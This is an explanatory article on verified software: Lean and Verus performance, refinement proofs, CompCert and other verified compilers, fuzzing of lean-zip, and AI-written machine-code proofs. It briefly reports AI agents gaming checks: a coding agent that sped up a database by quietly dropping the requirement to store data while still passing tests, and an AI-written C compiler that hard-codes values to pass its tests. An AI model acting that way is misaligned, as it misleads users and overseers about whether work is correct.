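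Verus and Lean treat overflow differently. Verus rejects ordinary arithmetic that might overflow. Lean accepts it because its 64-bit addition is defined to wrap around. Overflow then becomes a problem only when someone tries to prove that the result is the true sum.

*Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) shows this difference in a small program written in both languages. The program is a bitset, which represents a set of numbers below some limit d with one bit per number, packed into 64-bit words, so it needs d/64 words, rounded up. In Lean, Crichton could write this as (d + 63) / 64. In Verus, d + 63 might overflow if d is close to the largest machine integer, so Crichton divided first and then added one if there was a remainder.

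The Lean version is also at a disadvantage because its array holds pointers to separate objects that contain the 64-bit words, an arrangement called boxing. To read a word, the program has to follow a pointer, which may be much slower if the object isn't in the processor's cache. The Rust version stores the words next to each other in memory. A Lean programmer would need a specialized array type to get the same layout.

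### How Lean updates data that never change

Since ordinary data in Lean never change after creation, changing one element of a million-element array would seem to require copying the other 999,999.

Lean avoids most of this copying through reference counting. Each object in memory carries a count of the references to it. When the count falls to zero, Lean frees the memory. If the count is one when the program asks for a modified copy, nothing else is using the old version, so Lean overwrites it in place. Otherwise, Lean makes a copy. Counting takes some time because the program has to update the count in memory when it copies or drops a reference.

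A loop that changes each element of a million-element array makes a million writes if the array has only one reference. A leftover reference from before the loop adds only one copy of the array, because the first write makes the copy and later writes change it in place. But if each iteration keeps a reference to the version it started with, each iteration copies the whole array, for a total of 10^12 copied elements. At a billion elements a second, that takes about 17 minutes instead of a millisecond.

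Langley calls this a sharp edge because a seemingly minor edit can leave an inconspicuous reference to a large array, and Lean doesn't warn about it. The proofs don't expose the problem either, because both versions of the loop return the same array and every theorem about the result remains true. Verus programmers are better protected, since Rust requires them to copy large arrays explicitly.

### Proving a fast program equal to a slow one

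Refinement lets programmers have both a simple program and a fast one. They write a simple reference model and a fast version, then prove that the fast version does only what the model allows. For two functions, such as the slow and fast versions of FibFib, this usually means proving that they give the same output for every input.

If the two versions store their data differently, the proof also needs a translation between them. Crichton's bitset is supposed to behave like a mathematical set. A number n belongs to the set if bit n mod 64 of word ⌊n/64⌋ is 1, so 70 corresponds to bit 6 of word 1 (counting from 0). Each operation then has to agree with its mathematical counterpart. For unions, writing set(x) for the set that a bitset x represents, the condition is:

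```
set(union(x, y)) = set(x) ∪ set(y)
```

The fast union combines the bitsets one word at a time, handling 64 numbers with a single "or" instruction. The proof only has to cover one bit, which is 1 in the result exactly when it was 1 in x or y.

Fast code often depends on an invariant that the simple model doesn't need. A bitset for numbers below 100 takes two 64-bit words, which leaves 28 of the 128 bits unused. If a subset test compares whole words, an unused bit that is 1 in the first bitset and 0 in the second will make the test wrongly report that the first set isn't a subset of the second. So Crichton had to make "all unused bits are zero" part of the definition of a valid bitset, and each operation that builds a bitset has to preserve it.

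If C refines B and B refines A, then C refines A, so an agent can speed up a program in many small steps with a manageable proof for each. A step can also translate the program into another language. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation refines the original algorithm.

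### How fast are verified programs in practice?

Butterley's thread began with a question about Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. A blog post had reported that a Lean version took 5 microseconds per test and a Rust version took 7. Butterley doubted that Lean was really faster and guessed that the Rust code did more work. Himmel added that Rust can usually be faster because it needs fewer pointers and no reference counting, but that a Rust program can lose these advantages by copying and sharing data freely, as Cedar's does in a few places. He also thought such comparisons show little unless people measure the exact program they plan to run.

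In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura says Lean is about as fast as Haskell and OCaml, two functional languages that also manage memory automatically. That is a reasonable default expectation for Lean code, but speed varies a lot between programs.

**Langley's Zstandard decoder** is about ten times slower than the standard `zstd` command-line tool. The standard tool is highly optimized, while Langley calls the decoder a toy and wrote it to learn Lean. Language models proved the theorem about its decoding table in about 20 minutes, but they had to change the code first because Langley had written part of it as step-by-step updates (an imperative style), which Lean's proof tools found harder to handle. Making code easier to prove can therefore lead to a slower style, even though the proofs themselves add nothing to the running time.

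**lean-zip** is the compression library mentioned earlier, which an AI agent converted from the C library zlib under the direction of Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers. As *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* describes it, the work had four steps:

1. The agent wrote a readable version in Lean.
2. That version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. The agent stated and proved the main properties.
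4. It began writing an optimized version and proving it equivalent to the readable one.

The main theorem is about a round trip. For any data below the size limit and any compression level,

```
decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

where `.ok` means that decompression succeeded without an error. AI agents then made a long series of optimizations, and each had to leave the theorem provable. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, cites a benchmark on 212 MB of files, which lean-zip compressed in 4.57 seconds and a Rust library in 5.77. That is about 46 MB a second against 37.

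Other highly optimized libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory. Lorica doesn't report the benchmark's processor or the sizes of the compressed files. The sizes matter because a compressor can save time by compressing less, and the round-trip theorem would still hold. The result is good evidence that Lean code can compete with an ordinary Rust library, but not that it can match the best ones.

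Under Breitner's supervision, Claude used Lean to write the con-leche checker and prove it consistent. To check all of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than Lean's official C++ checker and takes about 100 seconds on eight threads. Fewer instructions don't always mean less time, since some take much longer than others. The two checkers also work somewhat differently, so the comparison isn't purely between Lean and C++. Still, de Moura reports no performance penalty, and Lean's users need proof checking to be fast.

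Amazon's authorization engine is the largest example in daily use. It decides whether to allow each request to Amazon's cloud, and *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* reports that it handles over a billion calls a second from more than 200 services. Engineers spent four years building a new engine in Dafny that behaves the same as the old one, and deployed it in 2024. *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization* describes how they used refinement, specifying authorization at a high level in Dafny and then implementing it efficiently.

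A summary of a 2024 talk by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports a 65% performance improvement. If this means that each decision takes 65% less time, the new engine is almost three times as fast. If it means 65% more decisions per second, each one takes about 39% less time. Either way, the baseline is the old engine, and a four-year rewrite might have made it faster even without any proofs. The example does show that verified code can handle a very heavy load. In addition to the proof, the engineers compared the new engine's decisions with quadrillions of real ones.

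### Assembly that Lean checks but doesn't run

An AI agent can avoid all of Lean's run-time overhead by writing assembly, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions. Lean then holds a model of the processor, the specification and the proof, but the computer runs only the assembly. Programmers have verified assembly for decades, but it took so much work that few tried it for anything besides cryptography.

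zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes agents that write programs this way for RISC-V, a simple processor design. The programs run on virtual machines that produce a cryptographic proof that a given input led to a given output. Producing that proof is slow, so developers want as few instructions as possible. They also want no bugs, because the published proof reveals almost nothing about what went wrong.

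One of the programs adds two 256-bit numbers for Ethereum, a blockchain platform. The RISC-V registers it uses hold 64 bits each, so the program splits each number into four pieces and carries from one piece to the next, as in addition by hand. To find the carry, it checks whether the sum of two pieces is smaller than one of them. With 8-bit pieces, for example, 200 + 100 wraps around to 44, which is less than 100, so there is a carry. The program takes 30 instructions.

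Its specification is a Hoare triple in separation logic. Before the code runs, one memory location contains a and the next contains b. Afterwards, the second location contains a + b, and the stack pointer, which marks the top of a stack of numbers, has moved up one location. The proof takes another 20 lines.

The author considered a verified C compiler, but its output runs up to 20% slower than ordinary optimized C. Assembly is also simpler to reason about than C in one way, because it has no undefined behaviour to rule out and little to keep track of besides registers and memory. The post is evidence that agents can write and prove such code, but it gives no timings to show whether the code is faster.

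*FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) reports timings for a verified program that prints FizzBuzz, a counting game that replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz", and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". Programmers have competed for years to print it as fast as possible. AI agents wrote this version over a few weeks, in 1,053 lines of assembly for x86-64, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. One Lean theorem shows that the program prints exactly the right bytes, for any number of lines and on up to 64 threads.

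The program averaged about 336 GB of output a second over ten runs, and its slowest run reached 334 GB. The record for a program written by a person was 224 GB a second, but that was set on an older processor, a Ryzen 9 5950X, while the new program ran on a Ryzen 9 9950X. The 50% gain is therefore partly due to the processor. Gopinathan writes that the new program's slowest run also beat the fastest run of a human-written program on the same machine, which is a fairer comparison. The tests ran with the operating system's protections against certain processor attacks switched off, whereas most servers would keep them on.

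The theorem is only as reliable as its model of the processor and Linux, which the agents also built. The model's accuracy matters more than usual here because record-setting FizzBuzz programs use a Linux system call that can pass memory to the reading program without copying it. If the writing program reuses that memory before the reader has finished with it, the reader gets the wrong bytes. If the model got this detail wrong, a faulty program could still have a valid proof.

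Langley tried something similar in July 2026 with an existing model of ARM processors and got only tiny functions to work. An example included with the model, counting the 1s in a binary number, needed more memory than Langley's computer had. By December, Gopinathan's agents could verify a whole multi-threaded program. This suggests fast progress, although the two used different models and methods, and Langley spent less effort.

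zkSecurity's post calls assembly with Lean proofs the final form of software development, because any language's abstractions can be rebuilt inside Lean. I.e., the programmer would keep the conveniences of a compiler as Lean definitions and theorems. For most software this seems premature. Assembly works on only one family of processors, so moving to another means new code and a new proof, though the specification could stay mostly the same. It makes more sense for a short piece of code that runs constantly.

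### Do proofs make optimization safer?

De Moura describes proofs as guardrails that let AI try optimizations that engineers might hesitate to make. A programmer who finds a fragile trick has to weigh the extra speed against the chance of a bug that no test will catch. An agent that has to prove its code correct can try the trick, because the checker will reject it if it breaks the specification.

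Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The result still passed its tests. A theorem that saved data can always be read back would have ruled this out, but someone would have had to think of stating it, and that person could also have written a test. The theorem would, however, also rule out subtler versions of the shortcut that a test could miss, such as losing data only after a particular sequence of operations.

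AWS reports this kind of benefit for human engineers. In one of its systems, automated reasoning gave them the confidence to release updates every one or two months instead of three or four times a year.

Agents can also make large improvements without proofs:

| Work | Speedup | How they checked correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Rust libraries | 2 to 20 times | Guardrails and constraints in the instructions, but no proofs |
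| Programs for graphics processors | 4.4 times | Checks outside the model |
| Two functions from a particle simulator | 14 and 24 times | Formal checks, numerical comparisons and physics tests |

The first row comes from *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026), the second from *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026), and the third from *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* (Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh, 2026). The speedups shouldn't be ranked because their baselines are very different (the last row compares a graphics processor with an ordinary one). But together they weaken any claim that agents need proofs to optimize aggressively.

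Proofs would also be awkward for much of this work. Numerical programs often run faster when they add numbers in a different order, but because of rounding, the fast version no longer gives exactly the same results as the slow one. Less formal methods worked well for Jha and colleagues. When they recorded why earlier attempts had failed and enforced restrictions based on those failures, the share of new attempts that passed the required checks rose from 55% to 90%.

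Proofs are most useful for optimizing programs that have an exact specification and whose bugs are rare but serious, such as programs for compression, access control and cryptography. A proof doesn't show that a change makes a program faster, because a slower program can satisfy the same theorem, so an agent still has to run a benchmark.

### The cost of checking

Verification moves some of the work from running a program to developing it. When an agent changes the code, Lean may have to rerun the tactics in every proof that depends on the changed code, and the agent uses tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) to repair any proofs that break.

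Slow checks can limit the search. Dumoulin ran over a thousand agents at once and found that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, determined how far the search could scale. If each candidate also needed a proof that took 20 minutes, agents would get through far fewer. A sensible approach is to test and time each candidate first, and try to prove only those that run faster.

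Agents can also optimize proofs. In *UnderPar* (Chen, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote 60 existing Lean proofs, with a budget of $3 each. The new proofs were 74% shorter and took Lean 80% less work to process. Before the agents started, simple text edits made without AI raised the average score on 47 problems from 33.2 to 39.8. Each edit was kept only if Lean accepted the result and the score improved. Proofs evidently contain a lot of waste, which nobody had much reason to remove when checking was a small part of the work.

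Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, and de Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million. He writes that the current way of rechecking proofs with independent checkers doesn't scale to projects of this size, and that Lean needs more compact files and a way to recheck only what has changed.

Whether this work is worthwhile depends on how often the program runs, because developers need to produce a proof only once per version, but slow code takes extra time on every run. At a billion calls a second, saving one microsecond per call frees up about a thousand processor cores, which would be enough to produce a great many proofs. For a script that someone runs once a week, the proof could easily use more computing time than all of the script's runs combined.

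## What does a verified compiler add?

Most of the proofs described so far are about source code, but a processor runs machine code. If the compiler translates a correct program wrongly, the executable is wrong even though the proof is valid. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of the C compiler GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, that miscompiled a tiny function comparing 1 with 255. The compiled function reported that 1 was larger.

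Compiler bugs are a small risk for everyday software. CompCert's *Context and motivations* describes them as negligible next to the bugs already in the source code. But once a proof has ruled out most of the source bugs, the compiler accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk.

A verified compiler removes most of that risk. The best known is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and verified in Rocq.

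### CompCert's theorem

CompCert's main theorem is called semantic preservation. Suppose the compiler turns a source program S into compiled code C without reporting an error, and S has no undefined behaviour. Then every behaviour of C is one that S allows:

```
compile(S) = C  and  S has no undefined behaviour
        implies   behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(S)
```

A behaviour here is what the outside world can observe: the program's inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it finishes, fails or runs forever.

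The theorem allows the compiled program to have fewer possible behaviours than the source program, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In `f() + g()`, for example, the compiler can choose which function is called first. If `f` prints "f" and `g` prints "g", the source program has two possible behaviours, and the compiled program needs to have only one of them.

The condition about undefined behaviour lets the compiler remove unnecessary code. For example, a source program that divides by zero and never uses the result has undefined behaviour, but an optimized version that skips the division runs normally.

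The compiler may also refuse to compile a program. As Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so developers still have to test that a verified compiler is useful.

Running time and memory use don't count as observable behaviour. A compiler could therefore turn a calculation that always takes the same time into a branch that depends on a secret key, and still satisfy its correctness theorem. The compiled program could also run out of stack space.

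### Proving one pass at a time

CompCert translates a program in 16 passes, with ten intermediate languages along the way. Each pass has its own proof. If the first pass turns S into I, and the second turns I into C, the two proofs combine:

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(I) ⊆ behaviours(S)

A simple example of a pass is constant folding, which does arithmetic on constants in advance, so that `2 + 3` becomes `5`. In a tiny language whose expressions contain only constants, variables and sums, it works like this:

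```
fold(n)      =  n                     for a constant n
fold(x)      =  x                     for a variable x
fold(a + b)  =  the constant p + q    if fold(a) is a constant p
                                      and fold(b) is a constant q
             =  fold(a) + fold(b)     otherwise
```

We first prove that folding never changes an expression's value, whatever the values of its variables. This holds for constants and variables because `fold` leaves them unchanged. For a sum `a + b`, assume the claim holds for `a` and `b`. If they fold to the constants p and q, then `a` has the value p and `b` has the value q, so the sum has the value p + q, which is the constant `fold` returns. Otherwise, `fold` returns a sum of two expressions with the same values as `a` and `b`.

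To extend this from expressions to whole programs, we imagine running the source program and the compiled program side by side. A proof by simulation has three parts:

1. Choose a relation between the states of the two programs. Here, both programs are at the same statement, and every variable has the same value in both.
2. Show that the relation holds at the start.
3. Show that whenever the source program takes a step, the compiled program can take matching steps that produce the same output and preserve the relation.

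For the statement `x := e`, the source program stores the value of `e` and the compiled program stores the value of `fold(e)`. These values are equal, so the variables still match. For `print e`, both programs print the same number. Their outputs therefore agree for as long as they run.

The same proof would expose a faulty version of `fold`. Suppose the language has 8-bit integers that wrap around, so that 250 + 10 is 4, but `fold` adds constants as unbounded integers and gets 260. The proof then fails at the step for sums, because the folded constant differs from the sum's value.

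Most passes need a looser relation. Register allocation replaces a program's variables, of which there can be any number, with the processor's few registers. Consider this program:

```
a := 1
b := a + 1
print b
```

Nothing reads `a` after the second line, so `a` and `b` can share a register. After that line, the register contains 2 while `a` is still 1 in the source program, so a relation that requires every variable to match its register would fail. Leroy instead requires a match only for variables whose current values the program may still read. With this relation, the textbook rules for deciding which variables can share a register turned out to be exactly what the proof needed.

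### From the source code to the executable

Suppose a C program reads some numbers and prints the largest. Let Spec be the set of acceptable behaviours, in which the printed number is always the largest one read. A proof about the source code shows that the program has no undefined behaviour and that all its behaviours are in Spec. Together with CompCert's theorem, this gives:

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(S) ⊆ Spec

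If a source program has been proved to meet its specification, a verified compiler ensures that the compiled program meets it too. The compiler's developers need to prove the compiler correct only once, and that proof then applies to every program and every specification about observable behaviour.

A proof about C source code carries over to the compiled program only if it gives C the same meaning as the compiler's proof does. If the tool that checks the source code assumes that signed integers wrap around on overflow, but the compiler's proof treats overflow as undefined, the two proofs together don't establish that the compiled program is correct.

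### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled every program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result, since the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of behaviour that it leaves to the compiler.

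Over three years, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert has had wrong-code bugs, but they were in a part that nobody had verified. Six of them were in the front end, which prepares the source code for the verified passes. One made CompCert return 0 for a comparison that is always true. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor placed no limit on a number that has to fit in 16 bits. The assembler caught these two by rejecting the code.

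After CompCert's developers had fixed the front end, partly by verifying more of it, Yang and colleagues tested the compiler for about six CPU-years and found no more wrong-code errors. They never found optimizer bugs in CompCert, though they found them in every other compiler they tested.

CompCert does fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, which may explain some of the difference. But 11 of the wrong-code bugs in those two compilers appeared even with optimization switched off. Csmith also didn't generate floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers at the time, so the clean result doesn't cover those features, although CompCert's proof does.

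Miscompilation was already rare in the best ordinary compilers. On a million random programs, the newest versions in the study had wrong-code rates of 0.0054% for GCC and 0.0002% for LLVM. Compilers for less common languages may be worse. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) reports 25 such bugs in the compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Eight were in production releases and serious enough to receive a severity rating.

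### What CompCert costs

In 2009, CompCert consisted of 42,000 lines of Rocq and had taken about three person-years. The compiler made up 14% of the lines, the definitions of the languages 10%, and the proof 76%. That is about five lines of proof for each line of compiler, compared with 23 for each line of C in seL4. The ratio is lower partly because Leroy wrote the compiler as mathematical functions in Rocq's own language, so the proof didn't have to track changes to memory.

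The final theorem mentions only the source language and the assembly language, so people who rely on it need to trust the definitions of those two, but they don't need to read the proof or the definitions of the intermediate languages. The definition of the source language, a subset of C, took 1,100 lines.

By the project's own measurements, the code CompCert generates is at least twice as fast as GCC 4's unoptimized code, but about 10%, 15% and 20% slower than GCC 4's code at its first, second and third optimization levels. GCC 4 is an old version, and CompCert does worse on programs that do a lot of matrix arithmetic. In *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*, Monniaux (2023) tested a version with extra verified optimizations on a small ARM processor. The compiled programs needed 10% more processor cycles on average than with GCC at the second level, ranging from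 23% fewer to 87% more.

That trade-off suits aircraft software but probably not video games. In March 2026, CompCert qualified for use on a flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 airliners. According to the project, this was the first time developers of critical avionics software could claim credit towards certification for their choice of compiler.

### Where the proof stops

CompCert's proof starts after the front end has parsed and simplified the source code, and ends with a data structure that describes assembly instructions. Unverified code then expands some of these into several real instructions and prints them as text. An ordinary assembler and linker turn that text into an executable.

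*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists bugs from this last stage. CompCert printed the arguments of a rare multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. On four processor families, it could also silently generate wrong code for its built-in memory copy because it incorrectly tested whether two registers were the same.

Monniaux and Boulmé also describe errors that did no harm at the time. Some of the instructions that CompCert expands overwrote a register that holds a function's return address, but the formal description didn't list that register as overwritten. CompCert never kept anything important there when it used these instructions. If someone had added a common optimization that leaves the return address in its register, the compiler would have produced wrong code, and they point out that all the proofs would still have succeeded.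 This could matter for AI agents that look for new optimizations, because they may be the first to rely on an untested part of the processor model.

Other tools can cover some of these gaps. In *Formally verified compilation*, AbsInt, which sells CompCert, describes a program that compares the instructions in the finished executable with CompCert's assembly output.

### CakeML

CakeML is a functional language based on Standard ML. Its compiler is verified in the proof assistant HOL4 and produces machine code directly, so the proof covers the machine code itself, while CompCert's proof ends at assembly.

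CakeML's compiler can also compile itself. CompCert's developers use Rocq to convert their compiler to OCaml and then run the ordinary OCaml compiler on it, so a bug in either tool could corrupt CompCert. CakeML's developers can avoid this risk by using the verified compiler to produce its own executable. They still have to trust the HOL4 proof assistant, the processor model, and the hardware.

CakeML manages memory automatically and has a very different style from C, so a C programmer can't simply switch to it. But other languages can build on its compiler. PureCake translates a language similar to Haskell into CakeML, and Pancake, a language for low-level systems code, reuses the later stages of CakeML's compiler.

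### Where the verifiable languages stand

None of the popular verifiable languages has a fully verified compiler that people use by default.

| Language | Usual route to machine code | Verified alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | C#, Java or another language, then that language's compiler | A small subset, through CakeML |
| Lean | C, then GCC or Clang | Partly verified, through Rocq's extraction |
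| Rocq | OCaml | Verified except for the last step, the OCaml compiler |
| F* | OCaml or C | A low-level subset, through CompCert, with a proof on paper for the translation to C |
| Verus | The ordinary Rust compiler | No comparable route yet |

Dafny programs are usually compiled in two steps, neither of which is verified, as Nezamabadi (2025) explains in *Baking for Dafny*. Researchers have found bugs in Dafny's compiler by running it on random programs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls such bugs "particularly insidious", because neither a code review nor the proof will reveal them. Tests of the finished program can reveal them, so when Amazon compared its new authorization engine with the old one on real requests, it was also testing the compiler.

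Nezamabadi and colleagues verified a compiler from a subset of Dafny to CakeML. The compiler removes the assertions and invariants, gives every variable a unique name, and translates the rest. Even this simple translation could introduce errors. For example, the researchers' version of Dafny evaluates the arguments of a call from left to right, but CakeML evaluates them from right to left, so the compiler reverses them. The correctness theorem covers only programs that finish without an error, so a proof about the source program has to show that it does.

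They carried one program, the 91 function, all the way from a Dafny specification to a theorem about the compiled CakeML function. It is defined as

```
M(n) = n - 10          if n > 100
M(n) = M(M(n + 11))    otherwise
```

and returns 91 for every n up to 100. For example, M(99) = M(M(110)) = M(100) = M(M(111)) = M(101) = 91. The final theorem doesn't depend on Dafny's own verifier or compiler, and CakeML's compiler can then turn the function into machine code.

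The compiler has produced working machine code for 18 examples, including binary search. `Largest` would probably work too, since it needs only integers, an array and a loop. But the compiler isn't ready to replace the usual tools. The subset has no classes, algebraic data types or functions as values, and the researchers proved the obligations by hand in HOL4 because they hadn't yet connected an SMT solver.

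Lean has a different kind of gap, because its developers can attach a C function to a Lean definition, and the compiled program runs the C function instead. In proofs, a natural number is either zero or one more than another natural number, but the compiled program uses a fast library for large numbers. Similarly, an array is a wrapper around a list in proofs but a block of memory in the compiled program. Dima notes that Lean becomes unsound if the C code doesn't match the definition, and Lean doesn't prove that the two match.

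Dima's alternative route translates Lean into the small language that Rocq's verified extraction uses internally. Rocq's tools then convert the result into a form the OCaml compiler accepts. The compiled programs were about 2.5 times slower on average than those from Lean's own compiler, across a small set of benchmarks such as sorting and search trees.

Arrays caused much of the slowdown. Unlike Lean, OCaml doesn't count references, so it can't detect when overwriting an array in place is safe. Dima had to use a slower kind of array that preserves old versions. On array benchmarks, an unsafe version that always overwrote the data was about three times faster.

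This route also leaves a lot to trust, including Dima's unproved translation from Lean, handwritten OCaml code for arithmetic and arrays, and the OCaml compiler. It doesn't support input and output or fixed-width integers either, so it is more useful as an experiment than as a way to compile real Lean programs.

### What fuzzing found in lean-zip

Verifying Lean's compiler wouldn't verify the runtime, the C and C++ code that every Lean program uses to manage memory and read files. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Gopinathan tested both on the verified compression library lean-zip.

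Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case an AI agent that knew the code was verified would give up early. Claude then attacked the library with fuzzers, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs. It ran 16 fuzzers at once on six parts of the library, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 malicious files based on known attacks on zlib. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the code compiled from Lean, but did find two other bugs.

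Both bugs involve the field in a ZIP file's header that gives the size of the compressed data. lean-zip's archive parser passed this number to the runtime as the number of bytes to read, without checking it against the size of the file. The standard `unzip` program does make that check. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made lean-zip run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved any theorems about the archive parser.

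The other bug was the overflow in Lean's runtime. When the runtime reserves memory for n bytes of data, it adds 24 bytes for its own bookkeeping. If the header claims 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around:

(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which becomes 23

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, when Gopinathan reported it.

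Proving that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains would have prevented lean-zip from triggering either bug. But the runtime bug would still have affected other Lean programs, and a verified compiler would have caught it only if its proof also covered the runtime.

The absence of memory errors is good evidence for Lean but only weak evidence for lean-zip's proofs, because Java and safe Rust also prevent most memory errors without a proof that the program is correct. The result is stronger evidence about Lean's unverified compiler, because the memory checks ran on the C code that the compiler generated.

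### Claude's C compiler

In early 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler. According to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, the agents produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for less than $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL.

The agents tested this compiler but didn't prove it correct, and de Moura writes that it hard-codes some values to pass its tests. CompCert's theorem covers every program CompCert accepts, so it would rule out a shortcut like that if the shortcut gave wrong results for other programs.

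No AI-written compiler of this size seems to have a complete proof yet. The closest result is the 7,800-line proof described earlier, which Claude wrote for a single pass of CertiRocq, a compiler for Rocq programs. That pass names every intermediate result, so `f(g(x))` becomes "let y be `g(x)`, then compute `f(y)`". People had already designed the compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that AI models later extended the proof to programs that never end and to a richer source language, though "not without frustration".

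Compilers are a promising target for AI-written verified code because the theorem to prove is short and stays the same for every compiler. People already know how to divide the proof by compiler pass, so agents could work on the passes separately. The hard part to check would be the definitions of the source and target languages, since a mistake there could let an incorrect compiler be proved correct.

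Agents could also start with something smaller than a compiler. LambdaClass' *Verified Code Optimization in Lean 4* describes an optimizer for mathematical code that generates its rewriting rules from Lean theorems. For example, the theorem that a × (b + c) equals a × b + a × c becomes a rule for replacing one expression with the other. Adding an optimization means proving one more equation. The proof is complete for a simple rewriter, but not for the engine that searches for the best combination of rules, or for every step in the translation to C.

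### Checking each compilation separately

Instead of verifying a compiler, developers can check its output each time it runs, a method called translation validation. A program called a validator compares the source code with the compiled code and accepts the result only if it can establish that compilation preserved the source program's behaviour.

```
1. Run the unverified compiler on S to get C.
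2. Run the validator on S and C.
3. If it accepts, use C. Otherwise, report an error.
```

If there is a proof that the validator never accepts a wrong translation, these three steps together make up a verified compiler. Leroy notes that this is a good option when the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler.

CompCert itself uses this method to assign registers. Finding a good assignment is a hard search problem, so an unverified program does it. Checking an assignment is much easier, and mostly means confirming that no two variables share a register while the program still needs both. A short verified function checks the assignment, and CompCert stops with an error if the check fails.

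The seL4 project used translation validation to show that GCC's machine code matches the kernel's C code. Monniaux and Boulmé quote seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, who preferred this to CompCert because CompCert's proof might be based on a different interpretation of C from seL4's.

The main drawback of translation validation is that a validator will sometimes reject correct code, especially after an unusual optimization, because whether two programs behave the same is undecidable in general. A validator also has to run for every compilation, while a verified compiler needs its proof only once.

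An unverified validator can also be wrong. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes random tests of the commercial tools that hardware companies use to check that a chip design matches a C program. The tests found several bugs, including some that could make a tool accept a design that didn't match.

Translation validation could work well for AI-written compilers. Agents could keep changing the compiler, however complicated it became, and only the validator would need a proof. They would have to use only optimizations that the validator can check, or extend the validator and its proof. For a short piece of code, it may be easier to skip the compiler and prove the assembly correct in Lean.

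## Can AI prove code written in ordinary languages instead?

AI systems can also prove properties of existing programs in C, Rust or Python. Nobody will rewrite more than a fraction of the world's software in Dafny or Lean, so if agents can verify the rest as it stands, developers have less reason to change languages.

Agents have four ways to prove code written in ordinary languages. They can prove properties of the compiled machine code, translate the source code into a proof assistant's language, annotate the source code, or prove properties of a separate model and test whether the program matches it.

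### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project of the first kind. Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

All of the libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source software. For each library, developers have written small programs that pass a string of bytes from the fuzzer to some part of it. Such a program already implies a specification, because the developers expect it to survive any input. Claude therefore had something to prove without asking anyone what each library was supposed to do:

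```
for every input d smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled program, run on d, exits normally,
    with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 of the small programs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

The theorem has to include memory safety separately because machine code has no arrays, only addresses. If a program writes one byte past the end of an array, the processor changes whatever is stored there, and the program may still exit normally. The part about assertions can make the theorem much stronger. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original, the theorem covers the whole round trip.

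### Why machine-code proofs are so long

A proof about machine code needs a model of the processor, which describes how each instruction changes the registers and memory. Loops still need invariants, but the compiler has thrown away the variable names and types. For a compiled version of `Largest`, the invariant would have to include facts like these:

- One register holds the address of the array, another holds `i`, and a third holds `m`.
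- The memory starting at that address still contains the array.
- The return address is intact, so the function will go back to its caller.

The source-level proof gets all of this for free from the language.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq. A binary with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction.

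*SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine that compiles programs while they run. The engine and its C library have about 6,500 lines of C, and the machine-code proofs have 221,000 lines of Lean for RISC-V and 264,000 for x86-64. That is 34 and 41 lines of proof per line of C, compared with 23 for seL4's original proof about its source code. Excluding the lines generated by scripts, the x86-64 proof is about 50% longer than the RISC-V one.

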